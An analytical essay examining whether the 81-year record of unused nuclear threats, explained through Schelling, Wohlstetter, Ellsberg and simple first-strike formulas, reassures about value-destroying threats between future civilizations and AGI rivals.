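# Nuclear Deterrence as a Precedent for Threats of Mass Destruction That Go Unexecuted

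## What nuclear deterrence is asked to prove

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945, when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after bombing Hiroshima. Nagasaki was still the last case when Morning Star's *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026) marked the 81st anniversary. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, most of them Russian or American.

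Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Its defenders credit it with the absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) was more careful in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. He considered this absence the most spectacular event of the previous half century, and called it a stunning achievement or, if not an achievement, stunning good fortune. He also recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had declared nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to think this was exaggerated.

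Nuclear states kept fighting wars, so peace does not explain the record of non-use. The United States did not use its bombs in Korea when Chinese armies entered the war, and the Soviet Union did not use its own during a long and humiliating campaign in Afghanistan. In May 2025 two nuclear states, India and Pakistan, fought each other directly. India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, but SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

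### Threats and warnings

A threat is a conditional commitment to harm another party unless that party does, or refrains from, some act, even though carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) held that a threatener announces an act he would plainly prefer not to perform if the moment came. If he would want to perform it anyway, Schelling preferred the word "warning". A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since calling them is in his interest, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on great-power rivalry over advanced AI, applies the distinction to nuclear weapons. In its example, a state that promises to defend its own territory gives a warning, while one that promises a nuclear strike in answer to an attack on an ally makes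 a threat, because the strike might be so damaging to the state itself that nobody expects it to follow through.

One of Schelling's small games, between players called Row and Column, shows the structure. Column moves first. If Column takes the option it likes best, Row can accept this, which gives Column 2 and Row 1, or retaliate, which leaves both with 0. Row would rather have the 1, so Column goes ahead. But if Row has bound itself beforehand to retaliate, Column gives way, because that gets it 1 instead of 0. Column would do the same even if retaliation hurt Row far more. The threat's success depends on whether Column believes that Row is bound, so a threat to blow up both parties can in principle work as well as a mild one.

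On Schelling's account, an announcement is in effect a warning if the speaker has already removed his own freedom to back down. For instance, a driver who first goes too fast to stop, and only then tells the other driver, has changed his incentives before he speaks. An executed threat is one whose harm occurs, whether by decision or by accident.

### Deterrence, compellence and extortion

Deterrence uses a threat to stop another party from doing something it has not yet done. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling quotes the Soviet government's declaration of September 1962 that nobody could attack Cuba and expect to go unpunished. He contrasts it with another kind of threat from the same crisis. The United States had tried and failed to deter the Soviet Union from placing missiles in Cuba. The missiles were already there when President Kennedy decided to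 resist, so he had to get them out. He demanded their prompt withdrawal and sent the navy to stop further shipments, which left the Soviet government about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to risk a collision. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threatening harm to make another party act or give something up.

Compellence is harder than deterrence. A deterrer sets up the threat and waits, preferably forever, leaving any hostile move to the other side, while a compeller has to start something, set a deadline and explain how much will satisfy him. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance, which is easy to overlook, that the target won't be harmed if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only on a man who believes he will be safe if he stands still. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no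 reason to obey, and if he is armed, he has a reason to shoot first. A deterrer confirms the assurance every day that nothing happens, but a compeller has no such daily proof that he won't demand more. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

Extortion is compellence by a threat made only to extract a concession, and it leaves the target worse off than if the threatener did not exist. One case that fits is in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where a man with a gun and six bullets holds twenty others for ransom. All twenty would have been better off without him. Much compellence is not extortion. A theft victim who threatens the thief to get his property back is also using compellence, but the thief ends up no poorer than if they had never met.

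### First strikes, second strikes and mutual destruction

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the American president received a briefing on a nuclear first-strike option during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When Schelling considered a treaty limit on missile numbers in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he began with the missiles that would survive an enemy attack. Deterrence depends on those missiles because only they can punish the attacker, so a large arsenal that one attack could wipe out would be a poor deterrent.

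Under mutually assured destruction, or MAD, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. The United States and Russia, which together own about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, are the main current example. Schelling mentions an analogy, common in the 1950s, in which two enemies with poisoned arrows face each other across a canyon. The poison works slowly enough for whoever is hit to shoot back. Shooting back will not save the dying man, so deterrence depends on his enemy believing beforehand that he would do it anyway.

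### Why the record matters for the long-term future

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks how the far future could come close to the best one possible if people never agree on what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about agreement and somewhat more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognizable utopia and a small group wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Very advanced AI might help by making contracts that neither side can break.

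Threats could ruin this. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he thinks worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. This is extortion by a value-destroying threat, which is a threat to bring about something the target considers bad, whether or not the threatener cares about it. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves or withhold something he wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about those threats because they expect threatening to create a specific harm to give more leverage for the same resources.

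How much damage would such threats do if people carried them out? MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, gives a short calculation in a footnote. Call the value of the future 1 if all resources go to good uses. Let *x* be the share that goes to executed threats of the worst kind, and let *w* be the number of units of good that it takes to offset one unit of bad. Then

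value = (1 − *x*) − *wx* = 1 − (1 + *w*)*x*.

If *x* is 1% and goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses one percentage point because those resources produce nothing good and another because they produce something bad, which leaves 98%. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the same 1% subtracts 100 points from the remaining 99, and the future as a whole is slightly worse than nothing.

| Weight of bads against goods (*w*) | Value when 1% goes to executed threats | Share of resources that brings value to zero |
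|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | about 9% |
| 100 | −1% | just under 1% |

The two middle rows reflect MacAskill's own estimate, given elsewhere in the series, that suffering has about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness after allowing for moral uncertainty. At those weights, a 1% share is a serious loss but far from ruinous, so the alarming result depends heavily on the figure of 100. But *w* also depends on the resources needed to produce bads and goods. If some bads take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them, a given share of resources does more harm, and *w* could be large even for someone with moderate moral weights.

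A one-in-ten chance that executed threats take a tenth of all resources is the same expected loss as losing 1% for certain. A large enough threat can therefore greatly reduce expected value even if almost nobody expects it to be carried out. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the main types of moral view, assuming that executed threats take a small but meaningful share of resources. They still expect a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, if value has an upper limit, goods and bads are combined into a single total, and bads do not weigh very heavily. On the other views, they think such a future is unlikely or at best uncertain.

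A second kind of loss can occur without any executed threats. The two authors point out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and might lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. If *y* is the share that they surrender and that the winners spend on things of no value either way, the formula becomes 1 − *y* − (1 + *w*)*x*. Surrender alone can reduce the total to zero but no further, while executed threats can push it as far below zero as the weights allow. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* notes that a successful threat is one that the threatener does not carry out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept. If extortionists got everything they demanded, no threats would be executed, so a record of unexecuted threats does not rule out losses from surrender.

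MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into the problem and that there is little public writing on it. Their section on threats does not discuss nuclear weapons. Yet the nuclear record is an obvious place to look for reassurance about the first of the two losses, since hostile states with opposed aims have threatened one another with destruction for decades without carrying out the threat.

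### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the reassuring argument has four premises.

1. The nuclear threats were real.
2. They stayed unexecuted for a long time.
3. Identifiable mechanisms, rather than luck, explain why.
4. Those mechanisms would also operate between advanced civilizations.

It concludes that civilizations with different values could threaten what the others care about for very long periods without anyone carrying the threats out.

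The first premise requires a serious chance that a state which suffered the forbidden attack would have retaliated, and the existence of warheads is not enough to establish that. If the threats were always bluffs, their non-execution is little evidence about threats that the parties mean. The second premise involves both dates and a statistical problem, namely how much an unbroken run of 81 years can show about the risk in any one year. That is a long time in the life of a weapon, but very short compared with the future that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in view.

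Most of the history bears on the third premise, where Schelling hesitated between achievement and good fortune. A mechanism is something that made states less likely to carry out the threat. The usual candidates are arsenals that can survive an attack, threats that the other side believes, reputations that states want to protect, and safeguards against accident. Luck would mean that the same arrangements could easily have ended in nuclear war but happened not to.

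The fourth premise extends the argument from nuclear states to parties that may have very little in common with them. Nuclear threats are mostly meant to stop an opponent from attacking, and a state that carries one out can expect to suffer terribly for it. Alice instead uses her threat to get Bob's resources. She might lose almost nothing by mistreating the animals, and Bob may have no way to strike back.

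## Arsenals that survive a first strike

If a state would have enough weapons left after an attack to wreck the attacker's cities, attacking it would do the attacker more harm than good. The state can work this out too, so it has little reason to expect an attack or to strike first to save itself. When both sides have weapons that would survive, both can wait during a crisis rather than strike first.

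In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling calls the balance between two nuclear powers stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compares nuclear powers to the gunfighters of the Old West. A revolver allowed either man to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so the man who drew first had the advantage. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

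Deterrence therefore depends on protecting weapons more than people. A weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles counts as defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. In a 1960 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Schelling likened two such retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

In the late 1950s most Western commentators thought that this balance came automatically with the bomb. Albert Wohlstetter thought they were badly wrong. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) quotes the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane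 adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were in ten separate shelters, each strong enough to withstand anything outside the bomb crater, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack.

By his account, a force must clear six hurdles to strike back. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and it must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, get past its defenses, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any hurdle defeats the retaliation, so a weapon with an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would succeed only about a third of the time.

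Solving one problem often made another worse. Missile submarines were likely to survive an attack, but an enemy could jam long-distance messages to them or destroy the communication centers. Their missiles were also small, so they had less room for decoys to confuse the defenses. Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years and a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of roughly ten to one. Another popular answer was to keep bombers in the air. In 1956 American bombers averaged 31 flying hours a month, or about 4% of the time, including flights without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was always airborne and ready.

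Wohlstetter forecast that Soviet striking power would grow rapidly. American satellites soon showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than Western estimates had assumed, so the 1960s were probably less dangerous in this respect than he feared. His list has held up better than his forecast because it does not depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had in any particular year.

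He also doubted that the prospect of heavy losses would always deter an attack. More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and the country had recovered. Soviet leaders might expect to lose fewer people than that if they launched a well-planned surprise attack. If they also faced defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, striking first could look like the smaller risk.

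### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the basic calculation into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning in that way, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. A first strike is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* on average. Waiting is worth 0, because the state survives and nothing changes. Striking beats waiting only if *V* is greater than

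*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The table sets *I* at 1 and varies the other two quantities.

| Chance of disarming the enemy (*p*) | *V*\* when *D* = 100 | *V*\* when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 9,010 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.9 | about 12 | about 112 |
| 0.99 | about 2 | about 11 |

When a first strike has a one in ten chance of working, the prize has to be worth about nine times the damage from retaliation to justify it. At nine in ten, a prize worth an eighth of the damage is enough. Tan describes this threshold, *V*\*, as proportional to the damage, *D*, which is slightly off because part of the threshold comes from *I*. Each extra unit of damage adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the threshold, where *p* is the chance that the strike works, and that amount shrinks quickly as *p* rises. At *p* = 0.9, making retaliation ten times as damaging raises the threshold from 12 to 112.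 If the attacker then improves *p* to 0.99, the threshold falls back to 11, so bigger bombs are a poor substitute for bombs that survive a first strike.

The formula is very crude. It treats a strike as a complete success or a complete failure, although destroying 190 of 200 missiles would greatly reduce the damage from retaliation. It counts only *I* as the attacker's loss from a successful strike, leaving out fallout and damage to the climate. It also depends on the assumption that leaders whose weapons survived would use them, which is far from obvious. Its most serious omission is the risk that a state that waits will itself be attacked, which lowers the value of waiting.

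### The fear of being struck first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, compared three outcomes for each side: no all-out war, striking first, and being struck first. He then asked how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting, and called that probability the critical risk.

His idea fits easily into Tan's formula. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will attack if one waits, and *L* the loss from that attack. Waiting is now worth −*qL* instead of 0. Take a state that has nothing whatever to gain from conquest, so that *V* = 0. It will still prefer to strike once *q* is above

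(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *L*.

With *I* at 1 and both *D* and *L* at 100, the critical risk is 91% when a first strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy. It falls to 51% when that chance is 50%, to 11% when it is 90%, and to 2% when it is 99%. At 99%, even a peaceful state would be at the threshold for attacking if it saw a 2% chance of an enemy attack. Ellsberg warned that when forces are very vulnerable, even the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces could make a strike look rational.

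He used the concept to criticize a plan to base slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would do great damage in an American first strike but little in retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them. Adding them to the American arsenal seemed to strengthen deterrence a little, but it lowered the Soviet Union's critical risk, because the Soviet Union would lose more by being hit first. The missiles also gave the United States more reason to strike, which the Soviet government could see. Submarines and protected missiles have the opposite effect if they add much to retaliation and little to a first strike.

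Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a war that neither wanted. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on.

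Schelling's answer was more reassuring than the story suggests. In his numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so nobody attacks on purpose. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack at once. The tipping point is 50%, which is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9, the tipping point would be 10%. In this model, the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing, because the two sides attack on purpose only if the basic danger is already large enough to justify it.

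He did get a spiral when he assumed that both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that fears attack more will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes a mistaken response more likely. This puts the other side in greater danger, so it lowers its own standard of evidence. Forces that can survive an attack weaken the spiral because their owners do not have to decide quickly.

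A state may therefore gain by visibly reducing its ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying for the enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Numbers, dispersal and common failures

The number of missiles needed to disarm an arsenal grows faster than the arsenal itself. In one of Schelling's examples, a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles at an arsenal of 200, more than 800 at an arsenal of 400, and more than 2,400 at an arsenal of 800. A treaty that lets both sides keep many missiles may therefore be safer than one that allows only a few.

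The example assumes one warhead per missile. When each missile carries several warheads, an attacker can aim two or three at each enemy missile without building more missiles, and much of the benefit of large equal numbers disappears.

Dispersal works by giving the attacker many separate chances to fail. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that the outcomes are independent. On average, ten launchers will survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. But a deterrent may need more than one surviving launcher, and the chance that fewer than five survive is about 2.4%.

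Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single failure that disables every launcher, for instance because the attack kills everyone who can order a launch. The chance of losing the whole force is then slightly over 1%, more than 300 times the earlier figure. Building another 100 launchers would leave it at about 1%. In the threshold formula, with *D* still at 100 and *I* at 1, the common failure lowers *V*\* from about 3.8 million to about 10,000. The deterrent is still large, but its size now depends almost entirely on the probability of the common failure.

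Loss of command is the most often cited example of a single failure that could disable many weapons at once. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that recent technology has made command and communication systems, in particular, easier to attack. A design fault shared by all missiles of one type could also disable many weapons, as could a discovery that made every submarine visible. These risks are the argument for having submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, as the United States does. The three are not equally likely to survive a first strike, but a single discovery is unlikely to defeat all of them.

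### Are present arsenals still safe?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that it is getting harder for arsenals to survive a first strike. According to their 2017 brief for International Security, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a missile in a hardened silo (an underground concrete launch tube). By 2017, the chance was about 90%.

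With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, the older weapons would have left about 166 silos intact and the newer ones about two. Until recently, two warheads per target was the practical limit, because the explosion of one could destroy others arriving behind it. Press (2023) says in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem and made three or more warheads per target possible. If each warhead works 90% of the time and failures are independent, two per silo have a 13% chance of destroying all 200 silos, and three have an 82% chance. If those silos were a state's only deterrent, a third warhead per silo would lower an attacker's threshold from about 650 to about 23.

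Hiding weapons has also become harder. American-led forces had great trouble finding mobile Iraqi missiles in 1991. Press notes that militaries can now also search with drones, radar satellites and unattended ground sensors, and that computers can pick faint patterns out of far more data.

Critics answered Lieber and Press in letters to the newsletter *Physics and Society*. Saperstein (2018), a physicist, objected that they had shown no serious threat to missile submarines deep in the ocean, and that those submarines alone could retaliate devastatingly. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted the argument about silos but noted that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. China has since built several hundred silos. Carr and MacDonald also objected that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in finding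 weapons without comparing them with what countries could do in response to hide them. Lieber and Press replied that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and that mobile missiles and aircraft also rely on hardened shelters and command posts. They agreed that countermeasures work, but expected rich countries to afford them more easily than poor ones.

The case about silos is strong on the evidence offered, but the question is unsettled for submarines. The danger also varies by country, and is greater for North Korea than for the United States because North Korea has a small arsenal and a much stronger opponent.

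*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) concludes that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles with real success, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. If so, the United States refrained from attacking during years when Soviet retaliation was less certain than deterrence theory requires, and invulnerable arsenals cannot explain the whole record of restraint. A modest chance of retaliation may have been enough to deter American leaders, or they may not have wanted such a war on any terms.

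Press describes a long dispute about the first of these possibilities. Optimists hold that even a small chance of losing a few cities will deter almost anyone. Pessimists want retaliation to be close to certain, because deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in wartime. The threshold formula can support either view, depending on *D*. With *D* at 100, a 10% chance of retaliation deters anyone who values victory at less than 12, and with *D* at 1,000 it deters anyone who values it at less than 112. Most nuclear states have built their forces as pessimists would. China was long the exception, but Press says it has changed course.

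The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections, although these stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lieber and Press had warned that further cuts could be dangerous because they leave an attacker fewer targets. By that argument, losing the limits could reduce the danger. But the quickest way to expand is to load more warheads onto existing missiles, which gives an attacker more shots without giving the defender more launchers.

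### What AI may do to submarines, missiles and command

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how very advanced AI might end concealment by combining data from many sensors and detecting slight disturbances in water temperature or a submarine's wake. It then argues that the same technology would also help conceal submarines. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and AI could feed false images into an enemy's satellite data. An attacker who could not tell real submarines from false ones would have to assume a low *p*, so more deception might reduce the temptation to strike. It might also lead to an arms race, since neither side would know how its forces compared with the other's.

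Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also doubt that AI must win this contest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They point out that seawater limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can reach a sensor. Nuclear weapons are also simple devices that are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be easier to attack. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so an assassination could temporarily paralyze the force. A government that feared this could let more people give the order, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Either step would protect the ability to retaliate but make an accidental war more likely.

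In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory worry mostly that AI could find weaknesses in nuclear forces faster than engineers can fix them. Construction of the first American *Columbia*-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. If AI can find a weakness in months, someone could have years to exploit it before it is fixed. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed and never deployed, though they admit that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

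These are all forecasts, and they conflict, particularly about submarines. But a state can fear its enemy's AI even if it is wrong about what that AI can do. Press notes that even skeptics concede that operators will be less confident that their own forces would survive. In Ellsberg's terms, a government that believes its submarines are exposed will more readily expect an attack, even if the enemy has not found any of them.

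### Does a race to AGI allow a second strike?

Tan introduces the nuclear formula to contrast it with a race between two rivals to build AGI. Here *p* is the chance that the new AI is safe, and *D* is a catastrophe that hits everyone if it is not. The first to deploy gains *V* with probability *p*, suffers *D* with probability 1 − *p*, and loses *I* either way. The loser gains nothing if the AI is safe and suffers the same *D* if it is not. *D* therefore cancels out of the comparison, and deploying first beats coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*.

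With *I* at 1 and *p* at 0.9, that threshold is about 1.1, however large the catastrophe. A developer without a rival would weigh the whole risk and, with *D* at 100, would wait until *V* was above 12. Between 1.1 and 12 lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where both rivals rush to deploy something that each expects to be a net loss. A larger *D* widens this region, whereas in the nuclear case it makes a first strike less attractive. Tan concludes that the logic of mutually assured destruction fails for AGI because the loser has no credible second strike.

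The contrast depends on what each side expects its rival to do. The nuclear threshold is also twelve, since the same formula applies to the lone developer and the nuclear attacker. Only the value of waiting differs. Tan's nuclear state expects peace if it waits, while Tan's AI developer expects the rival to deploy anyway. If nuclear states were equally sure that the enemy was about to strike, the threat of retaliation would not deter them either. If AI developers could see one another holding back, waiting would avert the catastrophe and *D* would matter again. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice before the race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way.

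The claim that the loser cannot retaliate also looks too strong. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate in every field, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call questionable. Goldstein and Salib give a concrete reason for doubt. A country that loses the race but keeps working missile submarines can still destroy the winner's cities. This would protect its own territory, though probably not its interests in distant conflicts. Tan is right only if the winner's AI can also disarm its nuclear rivals, and whether it could is the open question about submarines and command systems over again. (Threats to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds are a different kind of deterrence.)

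### Safe first strikes, on Earth and between the stars

This stability may have been partly an accident of physics. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a Cold War with a "safe first strike", in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither side could then have been sure of retaliating. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, or would have expected to, and mutual fear could easily have started a war.

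Press lists three physical properties of nuclear weapons that make a disarming attack hard: they are small enough to hide, so destructive that missing even one risks devastating retaliation, and difficult to stop once launched. The most powerful weapons of an advanced civilization may not share these properties, and the nuclear precedent applies only to technologies that do.

Settlement across many star systems would help the defender's weapons survive. If an attack had a 90% chance of destroying the weapons in each of 1,000 systems, independently, the chance of destroying all of them would be negligible. Distance would also help. An attacker sees a target ten light-years away as it was ten years ago, and its weapon needs at least ten more years to get there, so it must guess how a hidden fleet will move over at least twenty years. Planets are much easier to aim at because their orbits are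 predictable. Populations would therefore be exposed while weapons were safe, which is the arrangement Schelling considered stable.

Very fast weapons would reduce this advantage. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. Fired from ten light-years away, it would arrive only about 37 days after the first light from its launch. At 99.9% of light speed, the warning would be less than four days. The attacker could also hit many systems at once. Wohlstetter made the same point about bases on different continents, because missile flight times are predictable and an attacker can stagger launches so that the missiles arrive together. Between stars, the light from the first impact would take years to reach the next target.

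But speed alone would not find a hidden fleet. Self-replicating machines might find one if they could spread through a system and search it. A shared weakness could also defeat any number of settlements. If they all ran the same AI software, an enemy who found a flaw in it could attack them all with a message sent at the speed of light. Survivors also need to know whom to punish. Generous and colleagues note that only a real chance of being caught deters a potential aggressor. A projectile from empty space may leave few clues, and distant allies would receive the evidence years late.

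Delay also weakens the threat of retaliation. If the attacker is ten light-years away, the reply would arrive at least twenty years after the first shot. Leaders who discount future harm by 5% a year would treat damage of 100 as about 38, and at *p* = 0.1 the threshold would drop from 910 to roughly 350. Leaders who expected to live for millions of years might discount far less.

Command may be the hardest problem. A base ten light-years from its government would wait twenty years for a reply, so it would need the authority to retaliate on its own. Wohlstetter warned that extremely decentralized control raises the risk of accidents. If 1,000 bases each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 1% per year and 63% over a century.

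## Why anyone would believe a threat to retaliate

A submarine that survives a first strike gives its government the means to retaliate, but by then retaliation would save nobody. It would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and it might bring further strikes on the survivors. If the enemy expects the government to hold back for these reasons, the submarine deters nothing. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) treats much of deterrence theory as an effort to solve this credibility problem. It also asks why, if each of two states can ruin the other, the two threats do not cancel out.

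### Solving the game from the end

Game theorists start with the last move and work backwards. Suppose an attacker decides whether to strike, and a defender whose weapons are safe from attack then decides whether to retaliate.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 10 | −1,000 |
| Attack and retaliation | −1,000 | −1,010 |

When its turn comes, the defender has already lost 1,000 and would lose 10 more by retaliating, so it does not retaliate. The attacker foresees this and strikes, since it expects to gain 10 by striking and 0 by holding back. Making retaliation a hundred times worse for the attacker would change nothing, because the attacker does not expect it to happen.

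Real attackers have reasons to be less confident. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), argues that it isn't hard to make people believe in retaliation for a nuclear attack, because vengeance is a powerful motive. If the survivors would want revenge badly enough to outweigh the extra loss of 10, they would retaliate, so the attacker doesn't strike and the game ends in peace. The attacker doesn't have to be sure of retaliation to be deterred. As with the first-strike threshold, the possible gain has to outweigh the likely damage. Here it no longer does once the chance of retaliation exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%, so even a defender who is 95% likely to do nothing is too dangerous to attack.

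A threat of nuclear retaliation is harder to believe when it answers a conventional attack on someone else. Pollack thinks it is only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence was entirely about West Berlin, which NATO troops had no hope of holding. An American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Berlin would be choosing to lose American cities that were still standing, rather than avenging cities already destroyed.

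A threat is usually called credible if the target believes it. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, calls a threat credible if the threatener really would carry it out. He separates the two because a bluff can deter and a sincere threat can fail. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland and would have backed down if France had resisted, but the French government thought he would fight. In 1939 Britain and France did mean to fight, but their threat failed to prevent the war.

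### Taking the decision away

One way to make a threat to retaliate believable is to give control of retaliation to someone or something that will not hesitate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) lists three candidates: people known to be eager to punish the offense, machines that retaliate automatically, and one's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme version of this machine, a computer wired to enough buried bombs to kill everyone on Earth. It would set them off if, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. In the game above, this removes the defender's choice. An attacker who knows about the machine compares a payoff of 0 with certain death, and does not attack. Kahn granted that the device would be frightening and persuasive, and that its retaliation would be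 very hard to prevent by argument. He rejected it anyway, because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could stop it.

The size of the threat also makes accidents worse without adding much to deterrence. If a doomsday machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of going off by mistake, the expected deaths would be about eight million a year. If a rival built one with a conflicting trigger, neither side could give way.

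The Soviet system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was more cautious. According to Soviet officers who later described it, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether the General Staff was still in contact. If contact had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

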